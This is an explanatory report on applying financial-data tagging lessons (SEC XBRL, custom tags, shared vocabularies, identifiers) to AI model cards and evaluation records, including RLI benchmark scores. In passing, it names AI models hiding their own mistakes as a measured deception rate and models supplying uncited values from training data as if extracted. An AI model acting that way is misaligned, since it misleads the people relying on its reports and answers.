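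In a 2026 report to Congress, the SEC reviewed the costs and benefits of machine-readable data. According to XBRL International's *The SEC tots up the value of tagged data*, the research in the report shows that tags make company information easier to process and share prices more informative. The costs fall mainly on companies and the SEC, but companies also benefit because their shares are easier to trade and they pay less for capital and audits. An AI developer probably wouldn't get those benefits from tagging a model card. Regulators, researchers and customers would get most of the benefit, so developers would have less reason to tag carefully.

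### Mandates that outlive their technology

Peirce also worried that a rule can keep a technology in use after it is obsolete. Until shortly before her speech, brokers had to store records on a system that nobody could overwrite, which they ran alongside the one they worked with. The SEC did not propose moving many brokers' filings from paper to electronic form until March 2023.

The history of XBRL is more encouraging. The SEC took nine years to replace the separate data file with Inline XBRL, but companies then switched quickly. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, found Inline XBRL in 2.8% of quarterly reports in 2018 and 97.5% in 2022.

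Peirce suggested that regulators put broad aims in the rule and technical details in manuals, which are easier to change. The rule might require only that filings be readable by both people and machines and use a non-proprietary format. This seems even more sensible for AI than for financial reporting, because developers' tests change faster than accounting does.

### How much tags help a model read a filing

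Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos measured the effect of tags in *Can AI be trusted with financial data?* They asked a language model for 26 accounting figures, such as total assets and current income tax, from a random sample of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. The model worked from plain text, HTML or XBRL data. The error rates below come from Markelevich (2025) and from Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*.

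| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors only | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

Most of the difference came from scale errors. The XBRL data gave whole dollars, so the model didn't have to find a phrase such as "in millions". If the scale errors are a share of all answers, as they seem to be, subtracting them leaves error rates of about 10.1% for text, 9.9% for HTML and 9.1% for XBRL. Nearly all of XBRL's advantage would then come from one attribute of the tagged fact, its scale.

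The improvement was largest for figures in the notes. AI disclosures may be more like those notes than like a balance sheet, because their numbers are scattered through explanatory text. The study covered only company accounts, so this is an inference.

When the model had the filing, it invented figures in under 2% of answers. More often, it took a real number from the wrong line, which is harder for a user to notice. The 9% of errors that remained with XBRL are hard to interpret because the reference answers may have come from the commercial databases that Markelevich says the team used. If so, some "errors" may reflect the vendor's deliberate adjustments.

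Markelevich describes the model only as "an untrained LLM", presumably a large language model with no extra training for the task. The team later repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, which suggests that the original was an older Gemini. The newer version made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. So a newer model isn't always more accurate, although one repeat is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

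Du and Tang ran an experiment that helps explain the gap. They put 432 questions about annual reports from 2024 to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Each question asked for a figure such as net income or for a simple ratio. An answer counted as correct only if the model also cited a source for every number it needed. The researchers varied what the model received:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
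|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 0% |
| Passages found by keyword search | 47.2% |
| Passages found by search, with tables kept intact | 58.8% |
| All the XBRL facts in the filing | 94.2% |
| Only the relevant facts, as text | 99.5% |
| Only the relevant facts, as XBRL | 99.6% |
| Only the relevant facts, as a plain list of names and values | 99.3% |

When a model was given the right facts, the format made almost no difference. The difficulty was finding them. Keyword search failed to supply a necessary fact for about 18% of questions, and the models declined to answer another 22.5%. Keeping the tables intact cut those refusals to 3.4%, but many of the extra answers were wrong.

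The 47% figure probably understates what a current AI system can do. None of the experiment's twelve set-ups gave the model the full text of the report or let it search again after a failed attempt. A system that can do either would probably close much of the gap. By contrast, all the XBRL facts in a filing averaged about 5,400 words, short enough to give the model all at once.

Each question in the experiment also covered only one company. A shared taxonomy should help most when someone compares many companies, so the result for the plain list doesn't show that a taxonomy is useless.

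### What the SEC and the vendors are doing

The SEC's report to Congress cited findings that language models make far fewer errors with structured data than with PDFs. It also described new tools that let analysts query tagged filings in plain language. Some of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside data. *XBRL in the Age of AI* (Vakilzadeh, 2025) argued that a model connected to XBRL data through this protocol gives more accurate and consistent analysis than one that works from raw filings or commercial databases.

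On 9 November 2026 the SEC held a roundtable on "machine-understandable data in the age of super intelligence", using President Trump's new name for AI. One panel covered how the market uses the technology and another covered its risks and costs (Alois, *SEC And AI*, 2026). Commissioner Mark Uyeda opened the event and Chairman Atkins closed it (Newsroom America, *SEC Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data Closes With Remarks From Chairman Atkins*, 2026). Atkins called the technology an extraordinary opportunity to make markets more efficient but warned that it depends entirely on the integrity of its inputs (Bulusu, *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*, 2026). Tags alone can't secure that integrity, because a model can read a figure correctly even if the figure is false.

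A tagging mandate also doesn't guarantee that AI products will use the tags. XBRL International's *Beyond the hype* briefly examined the AI company Perplexity's tool for analysing SEC filings and concluded that it relied mainly on the HTML. XBRL International promotes the standard, so it had reason to be disappointed, but AI products could neglect the tags in AI disclosures too, and a regulator that requires tags should find out whether anyone uses them.

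### Can AI do the tagging?

To tag a figure, a model has to find it and then choose the matching concept from the taxonomy. Du and Tang report that *FinTagging*, a benchmark for this work, found that models are much better at finding figures than at choosing the exact concept. XBRL International's *Is AI ready to revolutionise financial analysis?* (June 2025), apparently describing the same research, said that most of the time AI could not accurately identify financial meaning. Current models may well do better.

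As language models improve, they should get better at telling similar concepts apart, but that won't help if the document lacks the information that separates them. Suppose a model card gives a score of 41% and doesn't mention how many attempts the model had at each question. An AI reader could find the score but would have no basis for choosing between the tags "solved on the first attempt" and "solved within ten attempts".

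If a developer uses AI to draft tags before publication, the staff who ran the test can correct them, whereas a reader who uses AI to tag the card afterwards has to guess. Drafting with AI would also cut the developer's costs, but somebody would still need to check the drafts. British reviewers found companies that had apparently ignored their tagging software's warnings, and developers could similarly fail to check AI-drafted tags.

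### What a better model still can't extract

The main argument for asking authors to supply fields is that AI can extract what a document contains but can't recover what its author left out. XBRL International noted that Amazon doesn't disclose what it spends on research and development. No AI system can extract that figure from the company's annual report.

Readers can sometimes fill a gap in a disclosure from other sources. If everyone reports a certain test in per cent, a score of 41 is clear without a unit. Filling in a missing number of attempts is riskier. The test's instructions may specify one attempt, but a reader who assumes that the developer followed them will be wrong whenever the developer used a different number, which is when the omission matters most.

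With a public model, a reader could also rerun the test under known conditions. The rerun may be more useful than the missing detail, but it doesn't reveal what the developer did, and outsiders can't rerun tests on a model that the developer uses only internally. A missing definition is worse, because if a developer rates a risk as "high" on its own scale, only the developer can explain what "high" means.

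An AI reader may also fill a gap without flagging it. In a follow-up test, Du and Tang's models declined to answer every time they received no source, so they can detect a gap when their instructions allow for one. But with keyword search, about 10% of all responses gave the right value without adequate citations. Some of these values may have been extracted from the source but poorly cited. Others could have come from the model's training data, and in a finished dataset they would look the same as extracted values.

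The argument supports requiring authors to supply certain information more strongly than it supports requiring them to tag it. A law could require a sentence stating the number of attempts, and Du and Tang's results suggest that a model that found the sentence would read it almost as well as a tag. The practical advantage of a field is that software can reject a submission that leaves it empty. To check a long system card for the same omission, someone has to match every score with its conditions. AI could do that too, but a developer could more easily dispute an AI's reading of its prose than the fact that a field is empty.

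### Which items need fields

For AI disclosures, this reasoning suggests asking developers for fields where readers would otherwise have to guess, and leaving explanations as prose. The table is inferred from company accounts.

| Item | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model, exact version and release date | Fields | Everything else in the report refers to them |
| Test scores with their units and test conditions | Fields | Readers can't reliably recover a missing condition |
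| A risk rating on the developer's own scale | Field, with a definition in prose | Only the developer knows what its levels mean |
| Why an item is missing | Field with a short list of reasons | Readers can't tell a secret from something the developer doesn't know |
| Date of an incident, and whether it involved internal use | Fields | Officials need them to sort and count reports |
| Why the developer considers a risk acceptable | Prose | A label would hide the reasoning that readers need to judge |
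| How a safeguard works, or how an incident unfolded | Prose | The details vary too much for a fixed list |
| Which topics each passage covers | Prose, which AI can label later | Anyone can check the label against the passage |

A web form or a simple data file is probably enough for these fields at first. Developers can generate the tables in their model cards from the same data, so the two match. Embedded tags would be worth the extra work if many users needed to trace figures back to long documents, or if the file and the document still often differed.

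Regulators can still use AI to extract more data from the prose. They should publish it separately from the developers' own fields, name the model that extracted it, and let developers correct it.

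## Writing the shared vocabulary and limiting custom terms

Because AI developers can run the same test in different ways, a shared vocabulary has to define exactly what each reported result means. It also needs a rule for what developers should do when none of its terms fits. The SEC lets companies create their own tags when no standard tag fits, and they have created a great many.

### Why companies create custom tags

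No taxonomy can list everything a company might report. In draft guidance for taxonomy writers, XBRL International describes items that are specific to one company or a few. Some are predictable, such as results for each division, which many companies report under names of their own. Others, such as an extra subtotal a company chooses to show, are hard to foresee.

The SEC allows a custom tag for such an item "if and only if" the standard list has no appropriate one. The standard tag must be unsuitable "for reasons other than or in addition to an inappropriate standard label", so a company can't create its own just because it prefers different wording. In *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014), the SEC's staff recalled the example of a company that calls its gross profit "gross margin". The two terms have the same definition, so the company should use the standard tag for gross profit,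 though it can still print "gross margin" on the page.

Suppose the company creates a "gross margin" tag anyway, and an analyst uses a program to average its gross profit with that of three competitors. The competitors used the standard tag, for profits of 90, 120 and 150 million dollars, so the program reports an average of 120 million. The company's own gross profit was 400 million, which would raise the average to 190 million, but the program misses it because it only searches for the standard tag. It can't distinguish this case from a company that doesn't report gross profit at all. Validation rules for gross profit skip the figure too, so an error in its sign or scale is more likely to go unnoticed. A language model could probably infer that the two tags mean the same thing, but using the standard tag would have made that guess unnecessary.

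### How many custom tags are needless

*Flex or Break?* (Debreceny and colleagues, 2011) analysed the custom tags in a set of SEC filings from April 2009 to June 2010. For 40% of the tags, the taxonomy already had a concept with the same meaning. Another 21% combined or split existing concepts. New concepts made up 30%, though many of these were variants of existing ones. Most companies were new to XBRL at the time and the taxonomy was young, so the share of needless tags may well be lower now.

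By October 2013 all companies had to tag their accounts, and the SEC's staff looked at those that had created more than half of their tags themselves. The larger companies in this group generally had good reasons, but the smaller ones often created a tag when a standard one was available. On average, smaller companies used custom tags at almost twice the rate of larger ones, which surprised the staff because smaller companies usually have simpler accounts.

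The staff suspected the software. Three of the roughly 34 providers then in the market had prepared the filings of 64% of the smaller companies with high rates. The staff didn't give the three providers' share of all small companies, however, so the 64% may only reflect their popularity. Zvekan (2025), in *Socio-technical dynamics of XBRL extensions in Europe*, found a similar pattern in 2,448 filings from 2020 to 2023. Companies relying on outside providers were more likely to have unnecessary custom tags, and smaller companies again had higher rates.

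*Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that US companies with weak internal controls (the procedures meant to keep accounts accurate) were more likely to create custom tags. Companies that came under SEC scrutiny used fewer custom tags afterward. A high rate of custom tags could therefore help a regulator choose which filings to read closely, although it doesn't prove that any particular tag is wrong.

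The overall rate has barely changed. The SEC's yearly analyses, collected in *U.S. GAAP* (2024), put the average for companies using US accounting rules at 18% in 2017 and 17% in 2019. The rate rose in every size group in 2020. XBRL US (2025) reported 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024. Small changes may mean little, because the SEC's staff stopped listing text-related tags among its exclusions in 2021.

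The SEC tracks foreign companies that report under international accounting standards (IFRS) separately, in *IFRS* (2025). These companies choose tags from a different taxonomy, so even a large gap between the two groups' custom-tag rates wouldn't show that one is more careless, because the rate also depends on how complete the standard list is.

An average also doesn't show which figures are affected. Companies with very high custom-tag rates in 2013 had most of those tags in the notes, where unusual items are common. But custom tags for earnings per share, one of the most standard figures in accounting, topped XBRL US's list of errors in 2024.

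### What a closed list would lose

If companies couldn't create custom tags, they would have to leave unusual items untagged or choose the nearest standard concept. Choosing the nearest concept produces a wrong-concept error, which is harder to notice than a custom tag.

Many custom tags do carry information. The larger companies that the SEC's staff examined in 2013 often wrote definitions for theirs, although the rules didn't require it. They generally copied the definition of a similar standard tag and changed the wording to show a material difference. The 2025 research on internal controls also found that custom tags made financial reports more informative for investors once the SEC had reviewed them.

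CycloneDX shows how a closed list can go wrong in an AI format. It is a format for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, explains how to use it for AI. One field records how a developer trained the model and accepts only one of five values, including "supervised", "self-supervised" and "reinforcement-learning", so a developer who used two of these methods cannot record both there.

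OWASP's sample record describes Alibaba's language model Qwen-7B as "supervised". Developers usually start by training such a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, which is self-supervised learning. Many then add supervised training and reinforcement learning, so no single value describes the whole process. The sample follows the format and looks complete, so a reader has no hint that anything is missing. OWASP acknowledges that the design drew heavily on an older toolkit and plans significant improvements.

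A closed list of terms is probably riskier for AI safety reports than for accounts, because a safety report is most useful when it describes a problem nobody expected. But custom terms could let a developer with a poor result on a standard measure avoid comparison by inventing a slightly different measure. The rules should therefore permit custom terms but require enough explanation that using a standard term is easier.

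### How anchoring works

Anchoring links a custom tag to the nearest standard concept. If a football club creates a tag for income from stadium naming rights and anchors it to "revenue", software that doesn't recognize the tag can still classify the figure as revenue. But the software can't determine whether another club's tag for "sponsorship of facilities" covers the same income.

Companies listed in the European Union must anchor most custom tags in their main financial statements. Zvekan found tags without an anchor in 14.1% of filings. The rules exempt some subtotals, so a few of these tags may have been allowed.

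An anchor is only as informative as the standard concept it points to. XBRL International gives the example of a company that spends 30 million euros on managing its subsidiaries, outside its normal operations. The nearest broader concept in the example taxonomy is profit before tax. Anchoring to it shows that the 30 million belongs somewhere in the profit calculation, but links an expense to a profit figure. The draft proposes adding a standard concept for non-operating expenses, even if few companies would report that total themselves.

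An AI vocabulary would have the same problem if it had hundreds of named tests and only "test score" above them. A developer with a new test of whether models can help design viruses could anchor it only to "test score", from which readers would learn almost nothing. With an intermediate concept such as "biology tests", software could list the new test beside related ones.

### Setting up an AI vocabulary

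The steps below are inferences from financial reporting. AI developers agree on far less than accountants did when tagging began, so the first versions of the shared vocabulary should be short.

**Choosing a maintainer.** Someone has to maintain the vocabulary, answer questions about it and pay for the work. In US accounting, FASB maintains the taxonomy and the SEC requires companies to use it. A similar division could work for AI, with a standards body maintaining the vocabulary and regulators adopting each version. Developers should help write the definitions because they know how the tests work, but they shouldn't control the outcome. Researchers, outside testers and the officials who will use the data need votes too.

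Concepts need to be defined by how they are measured, because two developers could report entirely different things under a topic such as "ability to find security flaws". A usable definition specifies the test and its version, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the scoring method and the unit. XBRL International suggests first asking whether anyone will use an item as a separate piece of data and whether that justifies the cost to the people reporting it. Its draft also mentions adding a concept to the taxonomy early and making it compulsory later, which might suit AI tests that are still changing.

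Definitions also have to cover the numbers that accompany a score. In another of OWASP's sample records, Qwen-7B scores 58.2 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. The interval should contain the score, but the explanatory note gives it as "95% ±0.72", so someone seems to have centred it on the confidence level by mistake. With about 14,000 questions, the usual formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.582 × 0.418 ÷ 14,000), or about 0.8 percentage points, and an interval of roughly 57.4 to 59.0. If the vocabulary defined the interval as a range that contains the score, software could reject the record.

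**Allowing custom terms with an anchor.** A developer that creates a term should have to explain it in the same submission. An entry might look like this:

| What the developer supplies | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Share of runs in which the model hid its own mistake |
| Definition and measurement | 500 programming tasks with one attempt each; two people read every transcript |
| Nearest standard term | Rate of deception in tests |
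| Why that term doesn't fit | It also counts deception about other matters |
| Unit | Per cent of runs |

Software can list this result with other measures of deception, but it shouldn't use the result to rank the developer against others, because a narrower definition tends to produce a lower rate.

**Promoting common terms.** When several developers create terms for the same thing, the maintainer can replace them with a standard one. XBRL International's draft proposes that the term should be common enough, overall or within one industry, and fit the existing structure. Users should also need it, since being common is not reason enough. The maintainer should reject terms that would mainly serve a special interest, and wait if a coming change to the reporting rules would affect the term.

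Identifying candidates takes a lot of work because companies describe the same item in different words. It also happens late, since taxonomy authors often have to see how companies apply a new accounting standard before they add common practices to the list. AI regulators could move faster because they would have only a few developers' reports to read, and two or three similar terms might be enough to justify a standard one. The maintainer could publish a provisional term between yearly releases so that developers don't each invent their own.

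Every report should name the version of the vocabulary it uses. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends something similar in its guidelines on bills of materials for AI. It asks that each record give the name and version of its data format, and that authors avoid versions the format's maintainer has withdrawn.

The maintainer should never change what a term measures while keeping its name. If "tasks solved" counted tasks solved in one attempt in 2027 and within ten attempts in 2028, a model that scored 41% in both years would seem unchanged although it had probably got worse. The old entry should stay online with an end date and a link to the new term, because anyone reading an old report still needs the old definition. AI tests can become too easy within a year or two, so the maintainer will have to retire terms often. Developers can stop reporting a test once its term is retired.

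### Identifying developers and models

A record also has to identify the model's developer, and names are unreliable for this because the same developer could be listed as "Google", "Google DeepMind" or "Alphabet". Financial regulators have the same problem identifying banks and funds.

In June 2026 nine US agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Reserve, adopted common data standards under the Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022. The final rule, the FDIC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026), covers dates, currencies, countries and several kinds of financial product. It took effect on 1 October but changes no reporting requirement by itself. Seven of the agencies must write their own rules, due to take effect within two years of the joint rule, and they have wide discretion to adapt the standards or use others. The joint rule therefore shows what the agencies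 could agree on, but it will be some time before anyone can measure whether it improved the data.

The agencies chose the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code used worldwide, to identify companies. Anyone can download and reuse the codes for free, but a company pays about $50 to $100 to register for one and the same each year to renew it. Some commenters argued that a code with a fee isn't open. The agencies replied that the Act requires free access to the data, which the LEI provides. Other commenters pointed out that people acting outside a business can't get an LEI.

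An LEI would suit the companies with the heaviest duties under California's law, which can easily afford its $100 cost. The vocabulary would have to specify whether to report the LEI of the parent company, the subsidiary that trained the model, or both. It would also need another identifier for individuals who release open models. AI regulators could adopt the financial agencies' standards for dates and currencies, which would prevent confusion over whether an incident on 03/04/2026 happened in March or April.

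The agencies had also proposed a common identifier for financial instruments such as shares and bonds, the Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI), but dropped it after sharply divided comments. Some commenters feared that FIGI would give an unfair advantage to Bloomberg, the data company that developed it, even though Bloomberg had handed the standard to an independent body. An AI vocabulary that came from one developer or testing firm could raise the same concern.

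Commenters also disagreed about what one identifier should cover. The same share can have separate FIGIs for the company's stock as a whole, for each country where it trades and for each exchange. Supporters valued this detail, while opponents expected it to cause mistakes. Model identifiers raise a similar question. A name like "GPT-4" can refer to a family of models, one release, a particular set of weights, or a product with its own instructions and safety filters, and a test result for one of these may not hold for another.

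The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group separates several of these levels, listing one set of elements for the AI system and another for each model inside it, including the model's name, identifier, version, producer and hash. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two reports with the same hash describe the same weights. The hash doesn't cover the instructions or filters around the model, which need their own version numbers.

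For public models, OWASP recommends a package URL, an identifier that gives the website, the publisher, the model's name and a code for the exact version. Outsiders can use it to find the files and recalculate the hash. They can't do that for a private model. Its developer could still publish a hash for an auditor with access to check, but a typical customer would have to trust the developer's version number.

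Records should also show which model a new one comes from. CycloneDX has a field for a model's "ancestors", so a customer who learns of a flaw in one model can look for others that might have inherited it. In OWASP's sample, the ancestor's entry has no version, so the customer couldn't tell from the record whether the developer had used the flawed release.

### "Intended use" in existing AI vocabularies

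A new vocabulary could build on existing work. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents a one-page summary of an AI system for the EU AI Act, with a matching data file that uses the AI Risk Ontology, a list of concepts and the relations between them. SPDX, another bill-of-materials format, has been an international standard since 2021, and a draft ISO/IEC revision covers SPDX 3, which added fields for AI. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the kinds of information that organisations can disclose about an AI system. It can help people decide which topics to cover, but those topics would still need a data format.

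"Intended use" is a good test of how well such vocabularies fit together, since almost every model card has a section on it. Golpayegani and colleagues illustrated their design with a hypothetical program that watches students through a webcam during online exams and flags suspicious behaviour. The table shows roughly where each scheme would put that program's intended use.

| Scheme | Where intended use belongs | Possible entry |
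|---|---|---|
| AI Cards | Five separate concepts: domain, purpose, capability, deployer and subject | Education; detecting suspicious behaviour; analysing faces; a university; students |
| SPDX | A field for the domain, and free text on how the software uses the model | "Education", and a paragraph |
| CycloneDX | Two free-text lists, one of users and one of use cases | "Exam supervisor"; "flagging suspicious behaviour in online exams" |
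| G7 elements | "Intended application area" of the system, and part of the model's description | "Education" |

The domain is the only part that transfers easily, and even there the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's examples mix sectors such as finance and healthcare with "real time", a label that describes speed. Only AI Cards has a separate field for the students, who have the most to lose from a false alarm. They are not users of the program, so they appear in CycloneDX only if someone mentions them in a use case.

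A program that matches fields by name can pair fields that have different meanings. SPDX has a field called "primaryPurpose", which looks like the "purpose" field in AI Cards but states what kind of software a file contains. In an SPDX sample record for a program that classifies sentiment, the field's value is "model". A conversion that treated the two fields as equivalent would list "model" as the purpose of an exam monitor.

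Converting from AI Cards to the other schemes is fairly easy, because software can join the five entries into a sentence. Converting the other way requires a person or a language model to interpret text that may never mention the deployer or the subject. This favours collecting the five entries separately. But AI Cards describes one use of one system, while a general-purpose model may have thousands of deployers and no particular subject. The model's developer could fill in those fields only for specific uses it had tested or prohibited.

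There is little evidence yet on how well developers would handle the extra detail. Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 students of law, data protection and AI, who gave AI Cards an average usability score of 66 out of 100. The students generally thought the data file would be useful, but tended to agree that people would need technical help to use the framework.

SPDX requires only the core part of its specification, not the AI part, so a file can be valid without mentioning what the model is for. A regulator that adopts an existing format should therefore publish its own list of required fields, along with a table showing where each one belongs in the other common formats. Developers that already produce an SPDX or CycloneDX file could then reuse most of it and add only what is missing.

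## Turning a model card into data fields

Even with a good shared vocabulary, software can only use what developers put in their model cards. Most cards include test scores, but far fewer include the test conditions.

### What model cards leave out

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, suggesting a set of sections but no data format. Many developers now publish their cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of those cards and found that developers had filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

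Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documentation of five leading models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and licence information under eight. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

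The researchers also scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each topic, a program searched the web, and three language models voted on whether the results covered it in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. This cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other developers scored below 60%. Models lost the most on tests of deception, which were worth four points per model. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points there, or 74%.

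These scores are rough. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking the votes against human readers' judgments. Also, "absent" may only mean that the search missed the right page, as keyword search sometimes did in Du and Tang's experiment with annual reports.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than model cards, and companies can supply information for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score out of 100 rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. That edition introduced new indicators and included some companies for the first time, so part of the drop may come from a harder test, much as new validation rules can raise the count of XBRL errors. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much work a company put into reporting.

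### What happens to optional fields

A Hugging Face model card is a text file that can begin with a structured header, which has labelled lines for the licence, language, training datasets, base model and test results. The website uses the header to filter searches. But a developer can publish a model without the header, and nothing stops the text below from contradicting it.

A database of test results gives an idea of how sparse optional data can be. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for such results, with few required fields, and a database that held more than 200,000 of them by May 2026. The paper measures how often each field was filled in, giving equal weight to each of the database's 31 kinds of source.

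| Field | Share with an entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of test items behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is | 23% |
| Model licence | 3% |

The weighting makes some of these fields look more complete than they are. The service that ran the model, for example, is missing or unknown in 98% of individual results, presumably because the largest sources leave it out.

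Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked the same database for the minimum settings needed to repeat a test. At least one was missing for 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database held results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

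These figures don't prove that developers kept the settings secret. Much of the database comes from leaderboards and papers, and a developer may have given a setting in a PDF that nobody converted. Either way, users who rely on the data don't have the setting.

Batzner and colleagues had a good reason to require so little, since a strict format would have excluded most existing results. A regulator that collects new results doesn't have this problem, so it can require the few settings that change what a score means and leave the rest optional.

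### A record for one test result

Anthropic released its latest models on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Remote Labor Index (RLI) scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The RLI tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people compare each result with a professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

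An evaluation record would store the 41.3% with everything needed to interpret it:

| Field | In Anthropic's results table | What a full record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Fable 5.2, safeguards on | The exact snapshot, and whether other models answered some requests |
| Benchmark and version | Remote Labor Index | The list of projects and the version of the test set-up |
| Score and unit | 41.3% | Projects accepted and projects attempted |
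| Number of attempts | Not in the table | Submissions per project, and revisions before each one |
| Effort and budget | "High effort" | The spending limit, and what the model used |
| Tools allowed | Not in the table | Agent software, applications and internet access |
| Who ran the test | Not in the table | Who ran the model, and who judged its work |
| Date | Not in the table | When the test took place |
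| Uncertainty | Not in the table | A range, and how the tester calculated it |
| Known contamination | Not in the table | Whether the model could have seen any of the projects in training |

Anthropic refers readers to its system card for the methods, so details missing from the table may still be disclosed there. But a spreadsheet copied from the table won't include them.

Scale Labs states that it calculates scores from 230 private projects and keeps another 10 public as examples, but the published scores don't fit a total of 230. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, which is impossible with 230 projects because 47 passes would give 20.4% and 48 would give 20.9%. With 240 projects, 50 passes give 20.8%. Fable 5.1's score of 17.9% also fits 240 and not 230. Its successor, Fable 5.2, therefore probably passed 99 of 240 projects.

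This matters for contamination, because a model may have seen the public projects during training. If Fable 5.2 passed all ten for that reason alone, it passed 89 of the other 230, or 38.7%, so the public projects can have raised its score by at most 2.6 percentage points. Readers wouldn't have to reconstruct this if they had the number of projects and a note on which were public.

**Uncertainty.** Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for these scores. With 240 projects, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4125 × 0.5875 ÷ 240), or about 6 points, for Fable 5.2 and about 5 points for Opus 5.5. Chance in the selection of projects is therefore unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between them, but it could explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is a single project. The margin doesn't cover disagreement among judges or variation in a model's work when it repeats a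 project.

**Tools and budget.** Differences in tools and budget could explain more of the gap in scores than chance. The RLI's first round had a limit of $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 because its output cost more, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The July agents also had better software, including a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The best score rose from 4.17% to 15.8% in the July round, but a reader can't tell from those scores alone how much of the rise came from better models. To compare the November scores, a reader needs to know whether all the models had the same software and a similar budget.

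The critic also makes attempts harder to count. An agent might revise a floor plan six times before submitting it, and the judges would count one attempt even though the agent produced several versions.

A limit in dollars doesn't buy the same amount of output from every model either. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), down from $50 for Fable 5.1, so the same money buys 25% more output. The record should include the number of tokens as well as the cost.

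**Who judged the work.** The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI system. The AI judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 17.9%, whereas the human judges had given it 6.25%. Fable 5.1's score in Anthropic's table happens to be 17.9% too, so GPT-5.5 would look as good as Fable 5.1 in a dataset that mixed human and automated judgements without labelling them. The AI judge ranked the models roughly in the right order, so its scores are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for human scores.

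**Model version.** A product's name doesn't always identify the model that did the work. Anthropic's safeguards send some requests about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, an older model took over on roughly 8% of tasks. Other testers could allow the switch or count each blocked request as a failure, which would produce different scores for the same product. Artificial Analysis now puts these conditions in the model's label. For example, the full name in its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* includes "Max, Default Fallback".

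Outside testers may also test an earlier version than the one customers get. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release.

METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. A field for who ran the test that offers only "developer" or "independent" would not show that Anthropic could edit the text, so the record needs another field for who could change the report before publication. Judging whether the score is credible is left to whoever verifies it.

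### Why a missing effort setting is like a missing scale

Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Reporting a score without this setting is like reporting a company's revenue without "in millions." The number is correct, but the reader can't interpret it.

A model's effort setting can greatly change its score. On a set of difficult programming tasks, Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum, according to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's system card. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every setting. The gap between the two models could therefore be about 6 points or 25, depending on the setting reported.

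More effort doesn't always help, however. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that on a later version of the same benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort setting and cost $14.19 per task. At the highest setting, it scored 45.7% and cost $44.70 per task.

A missing effort setting is harder to correct than a missing scale. An analyst who learns that revenue is in millions can multiply the figure by a million, but no formula converts a score at high effort into a score at low effort, because the difference depends on the model and the task.

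In Anthropic's table, every model ran at its highest available effort unless a note gives another setting. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is marked "High effort", which is below its top two settings, so its 20-point lead doesn't seem to come from a higher setting, though the models may have had different budgets.

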